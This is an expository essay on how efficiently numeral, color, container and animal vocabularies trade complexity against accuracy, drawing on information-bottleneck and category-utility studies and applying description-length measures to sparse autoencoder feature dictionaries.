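### The price of counting to a hundred

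Xu and colleagues kept the rules in their study of numerals. They compared how 30 languages name the numbers from 1 to 100. Six have only approximate number words, and 18 have exact words for a few small numbers. The remaining six, including English and Mandarin, are recursive, meaning that they build larger numerals from smaller ones by rule. Xu and colleagues wrote each system as a small grammar and counted the symbols.

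Kayardild, an Australian language, has five number words. The rule for *warngiida*, "one", has three symbols: the word, a definition sign and the number 1. The rules for the words for 2 and 3 also have three symbols each, because the analysis treats exact 1, 2 and 3 as primitives. The rule for the word for 4 has four symbols, since it defines the word as the successor of the word for 3. The rule for *muthaa*, which means anything higher than 4, also has four. The five rules have 17 symbols in total.

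Pirahã, spoken in the Brazilian Amazon, has three approximate number words, which cover about 1, about 2 to 4, and anything larger. Each word takes three symbols to define, for a total of 9.

Describing English number words takes 117 symbols. Each number from 1 to 12 has its own rule, and these twelve rules take 45 symbols. There is also one rule for the teens (8 symbols), one for the round tens (8), one for numbers such as "forty-seven" (13) and one for "hundred" (7). Another 21 symbols list the words that can fill the slots in these rules, and 15 record that "twen", "thir" and similar forms are variants of ordinary number words.

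If English instead had 100 unrelated number words, the first three would take three symbols each to define. The other 97 would each be defined as the successor of the word before, which takes four symbols. The total would be 9 + 388 = 397 symbols.

| System | Numbers with an exact name | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pirahã | none | 9 |
| Kayardild | 1 to 4 | 17 |
| English | 1 to 100 | 117 |
| 100 unrelated words | 1 to 100 | 397 |

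English and the list are equally precise, but English needs less than a third as many symbols. The entire difference comes from the 88 numbers above 12, which take 72 symbols with the rules and 352 with the list.

To calculate how much information is lost in communication, Xu and colleagues estimated how often people need each number from the frequencies of English numerals in Google's collection of digitized books. Need falls steeply as numbers get larger, which greatly reduces the average loss in languages like Kayardild. Suppose the need for a number n is proportional to 1/n², a common approximation, and a listener who hears *muthaa* considers all 96 numbers from 5 to 100 equally likely. Each use of the word then loses log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits. But people need it only 13 percent of the time, so the average loss is about 0.9 bits. If they needed all numbers equally often, it would be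 about 6.3 bits.

Xu and colleagues found that the languages in their sample were generally more informative than most hypothetical systems of the same complexity. The hypothetical systems that did badly tended to use broad categories for small numbers. Xu and colleagues used English to estimate how often each number is needed, and applied that estimate to all 30 languages, including those of societies that may rarely mention large numbers. The results were much the same with an even steeper distribution, which they thought might suit such societies better. When they assumed that all numbers are needed equally often, the real languages were further from the efficient limit.

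### The dispute over recursive numerals

Every recursive system names each number exactly, so its communication cost is zero, but these systems can still differ in complexity. Denić and Szymanik (2024) therefore proposed a different explanation for recursive systems in *Recursive Numeral Systems Optimize the Trade-off*. In the article's preprint, *Languages optimize the trade-off between lexicon size and average utterance length*, they point out that the six recursive systems of Xu and colleagues range from about 75 to about 150 symbols in complexity, while the simplest hypothetical system that is equally precise needs only about 50. By the standard of simplicity and informativeness, English could drop more than half of its symbols without losing precision.

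Denić and Szymanik suggest that speakers also want short expressions. A language with a word for 1 and none for any other number could still name every number, but 47 would be a chain of 47 ones with 46 plus signs between them. A language with a separate word for each number would have the shortest possible numerals and a huge lexicon. English lies between the two: "forty-seven" is 4 × 10 + 7, which has five symbols if we count both the numbers and the operations. The average length of a language's numerals is

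$$\text{average length} = \sum_{n=1}^{99} P(n)\,\text{length}(n), \qquad P(n) \propto n^{-2}$$

Denić and Szymanik calculated lexicon size and average numeral length for 128 languages. To find the best possible combinations of the two, they evolved artificial numeral systems over 100 generations. In each generation they kept the systems that no other system beat on both measures, and added slightly altered copies of them. The real languages all lay on or very near the resulting limit. Many of the 50,000 artificial systems with words for the first few numbers were well away from it, so having those words does not by itself explain the result. Words for 10 or 20 help because they shorten many other numerals.

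Yang and Regier, in *Re-examining the tradeoff between lexicon size and average morphosyntactic complexity*, accept the criticism of the earlier study, which Regier co-authored, but object to the artificial systems. Denić and Szymanik's method always picked the shortest expression for a number, so a system could form 11 as 10 + 1, 12 as 3 × 4 and 13 as 10 + 3. No known language switches bases like this. The method also did not allow for a word like "eleven", which English speakers do not reuse in larger numerals.

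Yang and Regier described real and artificial number systems in a single framework that states explicitly which base applies in which range. The 40 real languages they tested again lay close to the efficiency limit. All 40 were closer to it under the steep need distribution than under a uniform one or one that favors large numbers.

They also found that one fixed weighting fits these languages fairly well. Under this weighting, an additional word is worth having if it shortens the average numeral by about 0.022 symbols. "Eleven" shortens it by only 0.01, because the word saves two symbols compared with 10 + 1 but 11 accounts for only about 0.5 percent of need. Mandarin, which has no single word for 11, is exactly optimal in their analysis. They do not explain why the weighting has this value, and they mention that counting on fingers and toes might explain the usual lexicon sizes just as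 well.

### Regularity as a missing cost

Prasertsom, Silvi and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive numeral systems are highly regular and easy to process*, think that Yang and Regier assumed the answer when they chose their comparison set. The limits on bases make the artificial systems resemble human ones, but the theory doesn't explain why languages would follow those limits. Lexicon size and average length cannot explain it either. *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems* (2026) contrasts Mandarin, where 18 is 10 + 8, with an artificial system where it is 2 × 9. Both expressions have three symbols, and the two systems have the same lexicon size and average length.

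Prasertsom and colleagues measure regularity by how far one can compress the whole set of numerals. They represent a system as a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each arrow adds one part of a numeral, and every path from the start to a permitted stopping point spells out a number. They look for the smallest such diagram and calculate its size in bits:

$$\text{irregularity} = |Z|\,(2\log_2|S| + \log_2|\Sigma|) + \log_2|S| + |S|$$

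Here |Z| is the number of arrows, |S| the number of states and |Σ| the number of different parts. The description of each arrow must include the state it leaves, the state it enters and the part it adds. The remaining terms identify the starting state and the permitted stopping points.

Karo Batak, an Indonesian language, forms every number from 10 to 99 with the same pattern, so even 10 is "one ten". Its diagram has 6 states and 21 arrows with 12 different parts, and takes about 192 bits to describe. A list of 99 unrelated words would have 2 states but 99 arrows and 99 parts, and would take about 857 bits. Rules reduce the description to less than a third of its length, as they do in the symbol counts of Xu and colleagues.

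The second measure is processing complexity, the average number of bits needed to choose the right path through the diagram. Prasertsom and colleagues compared the 128 real languages with 10,000 random artificial ones. None of the artificial systems was both more regular and easier to process than the real ones. The real languages also did better than most of the systems that were optimal in the analyses of Denić and Szymanik or of Yang and Regier.

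Four systems, all from Yang and Regier's set, were exceptions and appeared more efficient than real languages. They have words only for numbers up to 5 and build all other numbers from these. Their expressions for large numbers are very long, but this adds little to the average because large numbers are assumed to be needed so rarely. No language in the sample works this way, so even regularity and processing complexity together do not fully separate real systems from other possible ones.

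Learning experiments have not settled which measures of efficiency matter. In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), artificial agents developed numeral systems close to the best possible trade-off between lexicon size and average length. This shows that learners can reach such systems, but irregular systems can also achieve that trade-off.

### Choosing the primitives and the alternatives

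Both the symbol counts and the grandparent example depend on what the researcher allows in a definition. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a hypothetical modal verb that covers every kind of necessity and possibility except the circumstantial kind. With negation among the primitives, its definition is "not circumstantial", with a complexity of 1, while English "may" has a complexity of 3. Without negation, the definition would have to list the three remaining kinds, and the verb would be as complex as "may".

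One remedy is to take the primitives from evidence other than the vocabularies under study. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik mention inferring them from how people learn new concepts. Xu and colleagues did something similar for approximate number words. They showed that a model of how people judge quantities without counting closely reproduced how speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, name quantities from 1 to 15. Another check is to repeat an analysis with different primitives. Steinert-Threlkeld, Szymanik and colleagues studied words such as "someone" and "anyone" and got much the same result after adding a new operation to the definitions.

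The comparison set needs similar care. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recommend choosing the possible but unattested systems before running any model, because otherwise researchers can adjust the set until the theory succeeds. The numeral dispute supports this advice. The same English numerals do well against hypothetical systems of equal complexity, badly against the simplest recursive system, and well again once short expressions count as a benefit.

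### Containers and nested animal categories

Names for containers and animals have no obvious grammar like that of numerals, but their categories can overlap or nest. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) applied the IB method to both domains. Speakers of Dutch and French named 192 pictures of household containers. No standard map of similarity exists for containers, so the researchers used data from 65 Dutch speakers who sorted the pictures into piles.

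The vocabularies of monolingual speakers deviated from the optimum by 0.16 bits for Dutch and 0.18 for French, about as little as color vocabularies do. Their dissimilarity to the optimal systems was 0.11 in both languages. Zaslavsky and colleagues also randomly reassigned the containers among the names, 10,000 times for each language. On average, the resulting vocabularies deviated by about 0.3 bits and had a dissimilarity of nearly 0.6, and none did as well as the real ones. This test is easier to pass than the one for color, because random reassignment breaks up almost any group of similar objects, while the altered color vocabularies kept the shapes of their categories.

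For animals, they described 113 kinds by 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed, such as "is big" and "is edible", and used each animal's familiarity to estimate how often people need to refer to it. As the weight on accuracy increased, the optimal system first separated fish from everything else, then added a category for insects and worms, and then divided the remaining animals roughly into birds and mammals. This partly matches a sequence that the anthropologist Cecil Brown proposed after studying 144 languages, although insects and worms appeared too early and snakes never got their own category.

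Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the same hierarchy might also describe the taxonomy within a single language. That would be a different use of the method, because each point on the efficiency curve is one complete system, with either a single category for birds and mammals or separate ones. English speakers have "animal", "bird" and "sparrow" at the same time and choose among them. Analyzing one point at a time leaves out the burden of keeping all three words and the benefit of choosing among them.

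### Dictionaries that combine features

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also work in combination. Suppose a language model represents each number from 1 to 99 by adding a direction for its tens to a direction for its units. A dictionary with nine tens features and nine units features could reconstruct all of these activations perfectly, and so could a dictionary with 99 features, one for each number. The larger dictionary has more than five times as many labels but conveys the same information about the number.

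The two dictionaries differ in L0, the average number of active features. L0 is always 1 in the dictionary of 99. In the dictionary of 18, it is 1.82 if all numbers are equally common, because most numbers need both a tens feature and a units feature. If frequency falls with 1/n², as in the numeral studies, L0 is only 1.05. The sparsity penalty favors the dictionary of 99 in both cases, but the advantage nearly disappears when most inputs need only one feature. Comparing the two therefore requires knowing how often each input occurs.

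Width and L0 correspond closely to the lexicon size and average length that Denić and Szymanik measured, and they also fail to capture how regular the combinations are. All SAEs combine features by weighted addition, so there is no separate grammar whose symbols we could count, but the combinations can still be more or less regular. One dictionary might use its "twenty" feature for every number from 20 to 29, while another uses it for some of them and has special features for the rest. The two could have the same width and the same overall L0. Description length, the number of bits needed to send an activation using a dictionary, would reflect the difference only if the code took account of which features tend to occur together.

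## Whether efficiency picks out one level of detail

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose one width, but the naming studies identify a whole curve of efficient vocabularies. The curve runs from a single word for everything to a separate word for each thing, and both extremes are efficient.

The earlier example of four colors in a row shows how much this leaves open. The table below repeats the best systems with one, two and four words and adds two systems that fall between them. In all five, each color has exactly one word.

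| Division | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | below 1.56 |
| 1, 2 and 3 together, 4 alone | 0.81 | 0.45 | never |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.64 | between 1.56 and 3.18 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone, 4 alone | 1.5 | 0.80 | exactly 3.18 (a tie) |
| Four separate words | 2 | 0.95 | above 3.18 |

The three-word system splits only one of the two pairs in the two-word system, which adds half as much complexity and half as much benefit as splitting both. It therefore ties with the two-word and four-word systems at β = 3.18 and is never the single best system at any other β.

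Efficiency ranks systems of equal complexity, so pairing neighboring colors is more efficient than pairing scattered ones at every β above 0. But the number of words depends on how much added complexity we accept for each bit of accuracy, and nothing about the four colors determines that.

### The part of the curve that languages use

Real vocabularies occupy only a small part of the curve. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, find that the languages of the World Color Survey all correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14. They point out that IB does not explain this, because the two extremes of the curve are just as efficient but neither appears in the data.

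That band of β is less narrow than it sounds, because the curve is nearly straight there and a small change in β covers a long stretch of it, with many different vocabularies. *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) puts the complexity of the survey's languages between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, which is the information carried by about 1.8 to 6.3 equally common words with sharp boundaries. The range in bits is also more reliable than the range in β, since complexity doesn't depend on how much blur the model assumes. Still, a separate word for each of the 330 chips would carry about 8.4 bits, so the languages stay in roughly the lowest third of the possible range.

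To test whether this requires anything specific to humans, Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a communication game. The speaker receives one color chip and outputs one word from a vocabulary of 1,024, which is more than enough to name every chip separately. The listener receives the word and two chips, and has to pick the chip the speaker was given. The networks learn only from whether the listener picks correctly, and get no reward for using few words.

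The researchers varied the difficulty by setting a minimum distance between the two chips. They used seven settings, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of all distances between pairs of chips, with 20 random starts for each. They analyzed the 60 runs in which the networks reached a success rate of at least 95 percent.

All 60 vocabularies lay close to the efficiency curve, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, much like human languages. Harder games led to somewhat more complex vocabularies, but the trend was gradual, and no two difficulty settings differed significantly. No pair of networks settled on a two-word vocabulary, and such vocabularies are also very rare in human languages. Even in a version of the game that could be won with two words, the networks used at least three, which Chaabouni and colleagues say they cannot explain.

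Perhaps the game simply doesn't reward finer distinctions. To check, they built vocabularies by soft clustering, a method that groups similar colors but lets a color belong partly to several groups. With enough groups, these vocabularies won every game:

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Simplest clustering that always wins (bits) | Most successful networks (bits) | Their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
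| 20 | 5.39 | 2.50 | 95.5% |
| 50 | 3.75 | 2.68 | 98.8% |
| 80 | 3.12 | 2.24 | 98.8% |

So the networks could have done a little better with finer vocabularies but didn't develop them. The improvement would have required much more information, though. At the hardest setting, clustering needs 2.9 more bits to win the last 5 percent of games. Some other kind of vocabulary might win every game with fewer bits than clustering needs.

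Chaabouni and colleagues think the explanation is that words are discrete, so a speaker can't send anything between one word and another. They tested this by letting the networks send blends of words during training. More blending led to more complex vocabularies, and the most blending also made them clearly less efficient. The speaker network's limited size can't explain the simplicity, because larger speakers developed even simpler vocabularies when messages were discrete.

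If this explanation is right, there may be much less pressure toward simplicity in an SAE, because the strengths of its features are continuous.

### Learning, needs and an explicit price

Before IB, *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (2013) noted this gap in an earlier account of color words as optimal partitions, which required the number of categories to be fixed in advance. The paper proposes that the small number of color names comes from cultural evolution, and supports this with the Category Game, a simulation in which a population gradually agrees on names.

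Carlsson and colleagues also simulated cultural evolution, and their results suggest that discrete words are not enough to keep a vocabulary simple. Their networks play a different game, in which the listener picks the speaker's chip from the whole chart and gets partial credit for a similar color. After a round of play, the speaker names 300 randomly drawn chips, and a new speaker learns from these examples. Because chips can repeat, the new speaker is given names for no more than about 200 of the 330 chips on average. It then plays the game with a new listener and passes on its vocabulary in the same way. This cycle repeats for up to 250 generations.

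When the networks played the game without passing their vocabularies on, many of the vocabularies were more complex than any in the survey, even though every message was a single discrete word. This game probably rewards fine distinctions more than a choice between two chips does. When each generation only learned from the last, the vocabularies were too simple, and about 6 percent collapsed into a single word. With both learning and play, all the vocabularies fell within the human range, even when the networks had 100 words available.

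This is a plausible account of why languages end up where they do. It also explains a case that IB gets wrong, since the simulated three-word vocabularies usually resemble real ones more than the IB optimum does. But the balance presumably depends on settings such as how many examples each generation sees and how long it plays. Carlsson and colleagues leave open which details of the process are essential.

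The way a single person learns might be enough to explain the upper limit. Gyevnar and colleagues trained a simple model of a child learning color words on 42 optimal vocabularies spaced along the curve. Below about 2.5 bits, the model learned them slightly faster and more accurately than it learned real languages. Above that, it took longer and made more mistakes. However, the model stores what it learns in a grid of 169 cells, and each example also changes the neighboring cells, so it has a built-in bias against complex vocabularies, as Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge. Ease of learning also can't explain why languages avoid the bottom of the curve, since a language with one color word is the easiest to learn.

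Communities may also differ in how finely they need to distinguish colors. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that people in industrialized societies have more use for fine distinctions because they are surrounded by manufactured goods in many shades. The researchers varied the difficulty of the networks' task to imitate such differences. The results fit the idea that need explains some of the variation between languages, but need alone did not explain why the range is so narrow. The experiment provides little evidence about the need for very fine distinctions, because the networks failed to learn when the two chips could be closer than the 20th percentile.

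In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a weighted combination of success in a color game, how well the listener can reconstruct the color, and a penalty on complexity. After the networks had learned the game, the researchers gradually raised the penalty. The vocabularies moved through the whole range of human complexity while staying close to the efficiency curve, and had only five words at a low-complexity point that the researchers illustrate. The same networks can therefore reach any level in that range, depending on the weight the researcher chooses.

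In another example from Tucker and colleagues, the task changes the categories but not their number. A passenger has two words to tell an inattentive driver which way the car is pointing. If all that matters is staying on a straight road, the most useful words mean "straight" and "veering". If the goal is to tell the driver as much as possible about the angle, each word should cover half the circle.

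Efficiency does not determine the categories, even at a given complexity. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial vocabularies with complexities in the human range by placing category centers at random on the color chart. All of them lay near the curve, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages. But 38 percent were quite unlike any language in the survey. When the researchers started their simulation from these, the average dissimilarity to the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

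### The basic level

One psychological theory does single out a level of detail. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that people first divide objects at a middle level, which they called the basic level. "Chair" is basic, while "furniture" is more general and "kitchen chair" more specific. They think this level exists because certain properties tend to occur together. For example, an animal with feathers is much more likely to have wings than one with fur. The basic level is the most general one at which members of a category still have a lot in common. Pieces of furniture share few properties, and a kitchen chair shares most of its properties with other chairs.

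To test this, they gave 200 students the names of objects from nine taxonomies and asked them to list each object's attributes. According to Tanaka and Taylor's summary in *Object Categories and Expertise* (1991), the students listed many more attributes for basic categories than for general ones, but only a few more for specific categories. People also preferred basic names for pictures and recognized objects fastest at that level.

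This is hard to turn into a formula. Rosch and colleagues used cue validity, which is based on how strongly a property such as wings predicts a category. But they note that if cue validity were a true probability, the most general category would always score highest, because every bird is also an animal.

Corter and Gluck proposed a measure called category utility that avoids this problem. For a category c and features f₁, f₂ and so on, it is

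$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right]$$

If a person guesses that a feature is present exactly as often as it is, the chance that the feature is present and the person guesses so is its probability squared. The sum is therefore the average number of additional features the person gets right from knowing the category. The factor P(c) increases the weight of categories that come up often.

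In a simple example, category utility is highest at the middle level of detail. Suppose beagles, poodles, robins and crows are equally common. Dogs have three features that birds lack, birds have three that dogs lack, and each of the four kinds has one feature of its own. If an animal's category is unknown, six features each have a probability of 1/2 and four each have a probability of 1/4, so the squared probabilities add up to 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625 = 1.75. For a dog, three features are certain and two have a probability of 1/2, which gives 3 + 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. Half the animals are dogs, so the category utility of "dog" is 0.5 × (3.5 − 1.75) = 0.875. For a beagle, four features are certain, so the category utility of "beagle" is 0.25 × (4 − 1.75) = 0.56. "Animal" scores 0 because everything in the example is an animal.

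The result changes if a person knows more about each kind:

| Features known for each kind | "Animal" | "Dog" or "bird" | "Beagle", "robin" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.88 |

Tanaka and Taylor found a similar shift in real experts. They asked 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience, to list features of animals, dogs, birds and particular kinds of each. Outside their own field, the experts listed many more new features for "dog" or "bird" than for the particular kinds, but within it they listed almost as many for the kinds. There, they also used specific names as often as basic ones and recognized specific categories just as fast. So experts kept the basic level and gained a second, more specific one that worked about as well. But expertise does not always have this effect. Tanaka and Taylor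 mention a study by Murphy and Wright in which expert clinical psychologists had less distinct diagnostic categories than novices.

Category utility also singles out a level only because it has a fixed penalty for extra categories, whereas IB leaves the weight on complexity open. In the first row of the table, the two middle categories have a total score of 1.75, and the four specific ones have a total of 2.25. Splitting categories can never lower this total, so the finest level always does at least as well as any other. The middle level scores highest only when we divide the total by the number of categories.

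### Corners on the curve

The curve might still favor one level of detail if it has a corner, where accuracy rises quickly up to a certain number of categories and slowly after that. The system at the corner is then best over a wide range of β, so we don't need to know β very precisely. Strouse and Schwab proposed choosing the number of clusters in a dataset by how sharply the curve bends. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, argue more generally that corners often mark the scales at which data separate into distinct groups.

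The example with four colors in a row has only a weak corner at two words, because two words are best only for β between 1.56 and 3.18, roughly a doubling. If speakers can use different words for the same color at different times, even this corner disappears, because a slightly blurred boundary between colors 2 and 3 does better than a sharp one at these values of β.

Now suppose that colors 1 and 2 blur only into each other, and colors 3 and 4 do the same:

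- color 1 has the meaning (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)
- color 2 has the meaning (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0)
- color 3 has the meaning (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4)
- color 4 has the meaning (0, 0, 0.4, 0.6)

Two words now give 1 bit of accuracy, and four words give only 1.03. Two words are best for β from 1 to about 34, or up to 25 if speakers can vary their words. This corner comes from a real gap between the two pairs of colors. Someone who knows β only roughly would have good reason to choose two words, unless they particularly needed to tell colors 1 and 2 apart.

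Tan and colleagues looked for corners in three real or mathematical datasets. They set a limit on complexity and searched for the most accurate division within it, instead of choosing a β. This finds systems that no β selects, such as the one in the first table that gives color 4 its own word and groups the other three. That system is the most accurate option when the limit is at least 0.81 bits but less than 1 bit.

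For the first dataset, they grouped the 26 letters and the space by how well each group predicts the next character in English text. The sharpest corner separates the space from all the letters, and another separates the vowels from most of the consonants. Many smaller corners appear where "q" gets its own group. Since "u" almost always follows it, "q" is very informative, and because it is rare, giving it a separate group adds little complexity in bits. If complexity were measured by the number of groups, "q" would not be worth a separate one. The choice of measure could also matter for SAEs, because a rare feature adds as much to a dictionary's width as a common one.

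They also tested two mathematical groups, each with 16 elements and a rule for multiplying them. The task was to predict the product of two elements from the clusters they belong to. Clear corners appeared at 1, 2 and 3 bits, where the clusters match the group's internal structure. These points lie on a straight line, so the method of Strouse and Schwab would have missed them. They stand out only because the clusterings that fall between them predict the product less accurately. The data therefore have several natural levels of detail, and the corners do not show which to use.

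The results for color were inconclusive. Tan and colleagues took about 80,000 objects from photographs and tried to predict what each object was from its average hue. Hue carried at most 0.12 bits of information about the object, and the curve had few prominent corners, which they take as a sign that the spectrum has no clear number of colors. But their method ignores the similarity between neighboring hues, and the photographs came from a collection that was not made for studying color, so the result is at best weak evidence about the curve for human color naming.

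Looking for corners among SAE features would be even harder. The search by Tan and colleagues can handle only about 50 items in practice, because its running time grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of items. Researchers would instead have to train dictionaries at a limited number of widths and compare them, and they could easily miss a corner between two of those widths.

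## Carrying the measure over to a feature dictionary

In the naming studies, a speaker turns a meaning into a word and a listener turns the word back into a guess about the meaning. The encoder and decoder of an SAE do much the same with an activation, and the other parts of the naming model also have counterparts:

| Naming study | Feature dictionary |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Encoder |
| Meaning | Activation |
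| Word | Active feature |
| Listener | Decoder, or a person who reads the features' labels |
| Need distribution | How often each activation occurs in the data |
| Accuracy | How closely the decoder rebuilds the activation, or how well the model works with the rebuilt version |
| Complexity | Description length, the number of bits it takes to send an activation |

Need is easier to measure for SAEs than for languages. Researchers can run the model on a collection of text and count, although the result depends on the text they choose.

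Accuracy is harder to carry over because it depends on an assumption about similarity. The color studies took theirs from CIELAB, which is backed by decades of perceptual research. With an SAE, the assumption usually comes from the squared error, which treats a reconstruction as nearly right if it is close to the original activation. No comparable research shows that this distance is the right one. A small shift in one direction may change the model's next word even though a larger shift in another direction has no effect.

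The alternative is to check how well the model performs with altered activations. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structuring Sparsity* by gradually degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model. The acceptable error depends on the task. The model classified images and divided them into regions almost as well as before, as long as the degraded activations still accounted for about 80 percent of the original variance. For estimating depth, it needed about 90 percent to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

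Studies of description length usually set a limit on error and look for the shortest code within it. This limit plays the same role as β in the Information Bottleneck (IB). A stricter limit requires a longer code, and choosing the shortest code doesn't determine how strict the limit should be.

### Description length before sparse autoencoders

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that lets us send the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the model itself. Adding parts to a model can shorten the description of the data, but it lengthens the description of the model.

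SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, an older technique for writing signals as sums of a few learned parts. Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, used description length to choose how many parts a dictionary needs. They add up three costs:

$$L(\text{total}) = L(\text{errors}) + L(\text{strengths}) + L(\text{dictionary})$$

The method first learns a dictionary of some maximum size, then removes any entry that makes the average description longer. On a set of photographs, it kept 250 entries and used 4.08 bits per pixel, about half the 8 bits needed to store a raw pixel with 256 possible values.

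Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) applied the same idea to neural networks and suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The researchers tested this on artificial data with a known number of underlying factors. The best trade-offs between error and total information came from dictionaries with exactly that number of features. They thought a similar result on real activations would be significant evidence for "real features". But when the group later tried the measure on a language model, it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed.

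### The cost of one activation

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gave the first full account of SAEs in these terms. They imagine sending activations to a friend who can tolerate a small error. The message is a two-part code: a list of the active features and their strengths, sent for each activation, and the decoder, sent only once. They compare this to sending a program's source code together with the compiler that makes it run. With enough data, the decoder adds very little to the message length per activation, so they leave it out.

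A short code can still be hard for people to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together must roughly equal the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader might have to learn how each feature interacts with the others, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has more than 300 million pairs. A powerful nonlinear decoder could probably compress activations further, but the meaning of each number would then depend on all the others. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder only adds features up.

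This requirement also determines how to count bits. If each feature has to make sense alone, the total description length is the sum of the lengths for the individual features, and the average length for one feature is the entropy of its strengths. When these entropies are unknown, there is a simpler upper bound:

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

D is the width of the dictionary, so identifying one feature takes log₂ D bits. B is the number of bits used to encode its strength.

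Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this bound to a dictionary of 25,000 features for GPT-2, with an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each active feature's strength. Identifying a feature takes log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits, so each active feature takes 21.6 bits in total and all 65 take 1,405. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

*Interpretability as Compression* also considers the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate feature for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one sequence of 128 tokens takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits, 7 times as many. In the comments on the online version, its authors confirm that they multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength. But their bound adds these bits, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits.

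| Code | Active at once | Printed cost (bits) | Cost by the bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per possible input | 1 | 13,993 | 2,006 |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 65 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | 5,376 | 5,376 |

The SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. The code with one feature per input moves from last place to second, and is now 1.4 times as long as the SAE's code instead of ten times.

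The comparison favors the SAE in one respect, because it explains only 93 percent of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing apart from rounding, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. But the bound overstates the number of bits the SAE needs, because it includes bits for the order of the 65 features, which doesn't matter. If we count only which 65 features are active, as Ramírez and Sapiro do for their dictionaries, the total falls to about 1,100 bits.

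### Fragments, strokes and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to see what kind of features the shortest code has. They compared SAEs with different widths and values of L0 but the same reconstruction error. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as the error limit allowed, to about 5 bits each, and calculated the entropy of every feature.

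Narrow dictionaries used many active features per image. These features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit, and the code was long because it had to include the strength of each active feature. Very wide dictionaries used few features per image, and these looked more like complete digits from the training data. Their code was long because each feature took many bits to identify. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and their features looked like pen strokes that can appear in several different digits.

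The strokes resemble the recursive numerals discussed earlier, where a small set of reusable parts covers many cases. Minimizing L0, the usual measure of sparsity, would not have led to the strokes, because L0 is lowest when every image has its own feature.

But this is only one small example, with a single error limit. Strokes are an obviously sensible way to take digits apart, but few people have such clear expectations about how to take apart a language model's activations. The features of the widest dictionaries were also somewhat noisy, because the researchers had to stop training early to prevent overfitting.

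### When splitting a feature saves bits

Description length also provides a rule for when to split features. Suppose one feature is active on French text and another on legal text, so both are active on a French contract. A larger dictionary could instead have three features that are never active together: French but not legal, legal but not French, and both. If features are either on or off, the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

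A feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per input. If French and legal text each make up 10 percent of the data, the dictionary with two features costs 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. The cost of the dictionary with three depends on how often the two occur together. If they are independent, 1 percent of the text is both French and legal and 9 percent is only one or only the other, so the cost is 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954 bits. Here are the results for three levels of overlap:

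| Text that is both French and legal | L0 with two features | L0 with three | Bits with two | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

In every row, L0 is lower with three features, so sparsity alone always favors splitting. Splitting shortens the description only when the overlap is above about 2.5 percent, that is, when more than about a quarter of French text is legal. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope this rule could prevent wasteful splitting, such as the dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts that earlier researchers found in one dictionary.

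But the rule depends on coding each feature separately. Suppose the sender first says whether the text is French and then uses a different code for "legal" depending on the answer. With an overlap of 8 percent, the original two features then take 0.680 bits, slightly less than the three narrower ones. No code for these inputs can be shorter, so splitting never saves bits if the code takes full account of which features occur together. The saving in the last row of the table therefore depends on coding the features separately as well as on the structure of the data.

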